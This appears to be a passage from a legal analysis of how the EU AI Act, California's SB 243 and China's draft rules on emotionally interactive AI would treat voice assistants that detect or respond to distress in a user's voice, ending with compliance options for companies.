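The assistant processes biometric data because it takes in the sound of the voice. Whether it infers emotion is debatable. The Commission's draft defines inference broadly enough to include machine learning systems that learn from data how to detect emotions. Zhao and colleagues found emotion-specific neurons in audio models, which is evidence that something like inference takes place inside them. On the other hand, the assistant never outputs a conclusion about the user, and a model could learn to give soft answers to shaky voices without representing any emotion.

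A voice assistant that infers emotion meets the Act's definition of an emotion recognition system only if inferring emotion is its purpose. Under the Act, a system's intended purpose is the use the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. An auditor who replayed the same sentence in a calm and a shaky voice could prove that tone changed the assistant's answer, but not that the provider intended it to.

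A rule based on stated purpose could reward companies for revealing less. Google Cloud describes affective dialog as an attempt to infer users' emotions from their voices, which is nearly the language of Article 3(39). A competitor with an equally sensitive model that advertised only "natural conversation" would fit the definition less closely, although its users would have the same experience.

The draft guidelines limit this strategy. In the part on general principles, the European Commission writes that if a provider presents a system as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system's intended purpose will include them. This applies especially where the system's capabilities make those uses feasible and foreseeable. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or advertising promote them.

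This could make a general assistant high-risk mainly because of what customers can ask it to do, rather than because of its gentle answers. Some audio models can label a speaker's emotion on request, so a business customer could ask one to report which callers sound angry. If the provider never ruled out this use, the Commission might consider emotion recognition part of the assistant's purpose. The provider could forbid such requests and train the model to refuse them. A business customer that repurposed the assistant anyway could take on the provider's duties.

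Excluding implicit sensing is much harder. A provider can write that its assistant is not intended to respond to emotion, but the assistant will still do so unless the provider retrains it or removes the sound of the voice from its input. It isn't clear whether the draft's test would then depend on the written exclusion or the assistant's behaviour.

Under a broad interpretation, answering a shaky voice more gently would count as inferring emotion. The ban in Article 5(1)(f) could then make it illegal to use almost any speech-to-speech assistant in an office or a classroom, even to look up a train time. Regulators will probably want to avoid that result. But a narrow interpretation would be too permissive, because an assistant could respond to every tremor in a user's voice without any of the Act's emotion rules applying.

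An assistant that senses emotion implicitly will probably not count as an emotion recognition system unless the provider advertises that capability. An assistant that labels emotions on request probably will, unless the provider effectively prevents it from doing so. The manipulation ban would apply to a general assistant even if it is not an emotion recognition system, because the ban depends on techniques and effects.

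Regulation 2026/1744 gives the Commission's AI Office sole authority over most assistants whose provider also developed the underlying model, such as ChatGPT and Gemini. The office can order a company to give it access to a system, explain how the system works and preserve data. It could therefore run the replay test itself and ask for the rewards used to train the assistant, which would reveal far more about the assistant's purpose than its advertising does.

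### Laws that expect a service to notice distress

The AI Act treats emotion recognition as a risk to be controlled, while legislators in California and regulators in China have been more worried about chatbots that fail to react when a user is in danger.

California's SB 243 took effect on January 1, 2026, and covers *companion chatbots*, meaning AI systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. Operators may not let these chatbots talk to users without a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. From July 2027, operators must also use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal ideation and report each year how many referrals they made. People injured by a violation can sue for $1,000 per violation or their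 actual damages, whichever is greater.

SB 243 applies to spoken conversations but does not mention tone of voice. The duty to refer a user arises when the user "expresses" suicidal thoughts, which most naturally means expressing them in words. A court might decide differently if a user sobbed while saying "I can't do this anymore", because the sob makes an ambiguous sentence more alarming. The operator could still argue that the law did not require it to listen for more than words.

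The statute exempts bots used only for customer service, so it would not cover the bank's assistant. It also exempts smart speakers that act as voice assistants, as long as they don't sustain a relationship or produce responses likely to cause an emotional reaction. A smart speaker could lose that exemption if it used an expressive speech-to-speech model.

In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft measures for AI services that imitate human personality and interact with users emotionally by text, image, audio or video. The draft would require providers to assess users' emotions and dependence on the service while protecting their privacy, and to intervene if they found extreme emotion or addiction. If a user explicitly proposed suicide or self-harm, a human would have to take over the conversation and contact a guardian or emergency contact.

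The draft would also require a reminder to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and stop companion services from obstructing users who want to leave. It would prohibit services designed to replace users' social lives, control users psychologically or make them addicted. This describes the December draft, and later versions may differ.

The Chinese draft goes further than SB 243 because it would require providers to assess users' emotions even when they have not mentioned self-harm. It does not specify which signals to use, so a voice service could rely on words, tone or patterns of use. However, a service that ignored audible panic might struggle to claim that it could recognise a user's state.

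### Whether one product can satisfy both approaches

A company can comply with both SB 243 and the AI Act without much conflict. Checking a transcript for suicidal statements does not make an assistant an emotion recognition system under EU law, because the check relies on words. The same check would cover the Chinese draft's strictest duty, since a human has to take over only after an explicit statement.

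This solution fails when a user says "everything is fine" while crying, because the assistant has to use the sound of her voice to notice her distress. The AI Act allows that outside work and education, but a component built to detect distress would be an emotion recognition system. The deployer would already have to inform users, and the high-risk duties would apply from December 2027. A company that built the detector for China could therefore also offer it in Europe, with more documentation and better records.

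The conflict would be sharper for a voice companion that a school provided to its pupils. The Chinese draft calls for such a companion to assess their emotions, which the AI Act generally forbids. The safety exception might allow a detector used only to find pupils at immediate risk of suicide. But the Commission reads the exceptions narrowly, so a system that tracked every pupil's mood to find the few in danger would be much harder to justify. The company would probably have to disable emotion tracking in its European school version.

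Most alarms from a distress detector may be false, so a shaky voice alone should lead only to a question such as "Are you all right?" The Chinese draft reserves its most intrusive step for explicit statements. In Europe, the company could keep the distress signal separate from sales and advertising, use it only during the call, and log what the detector did without storing the recording. Regulators could then test the detector, and the company would have less opportunity to exploit a customer's fear.
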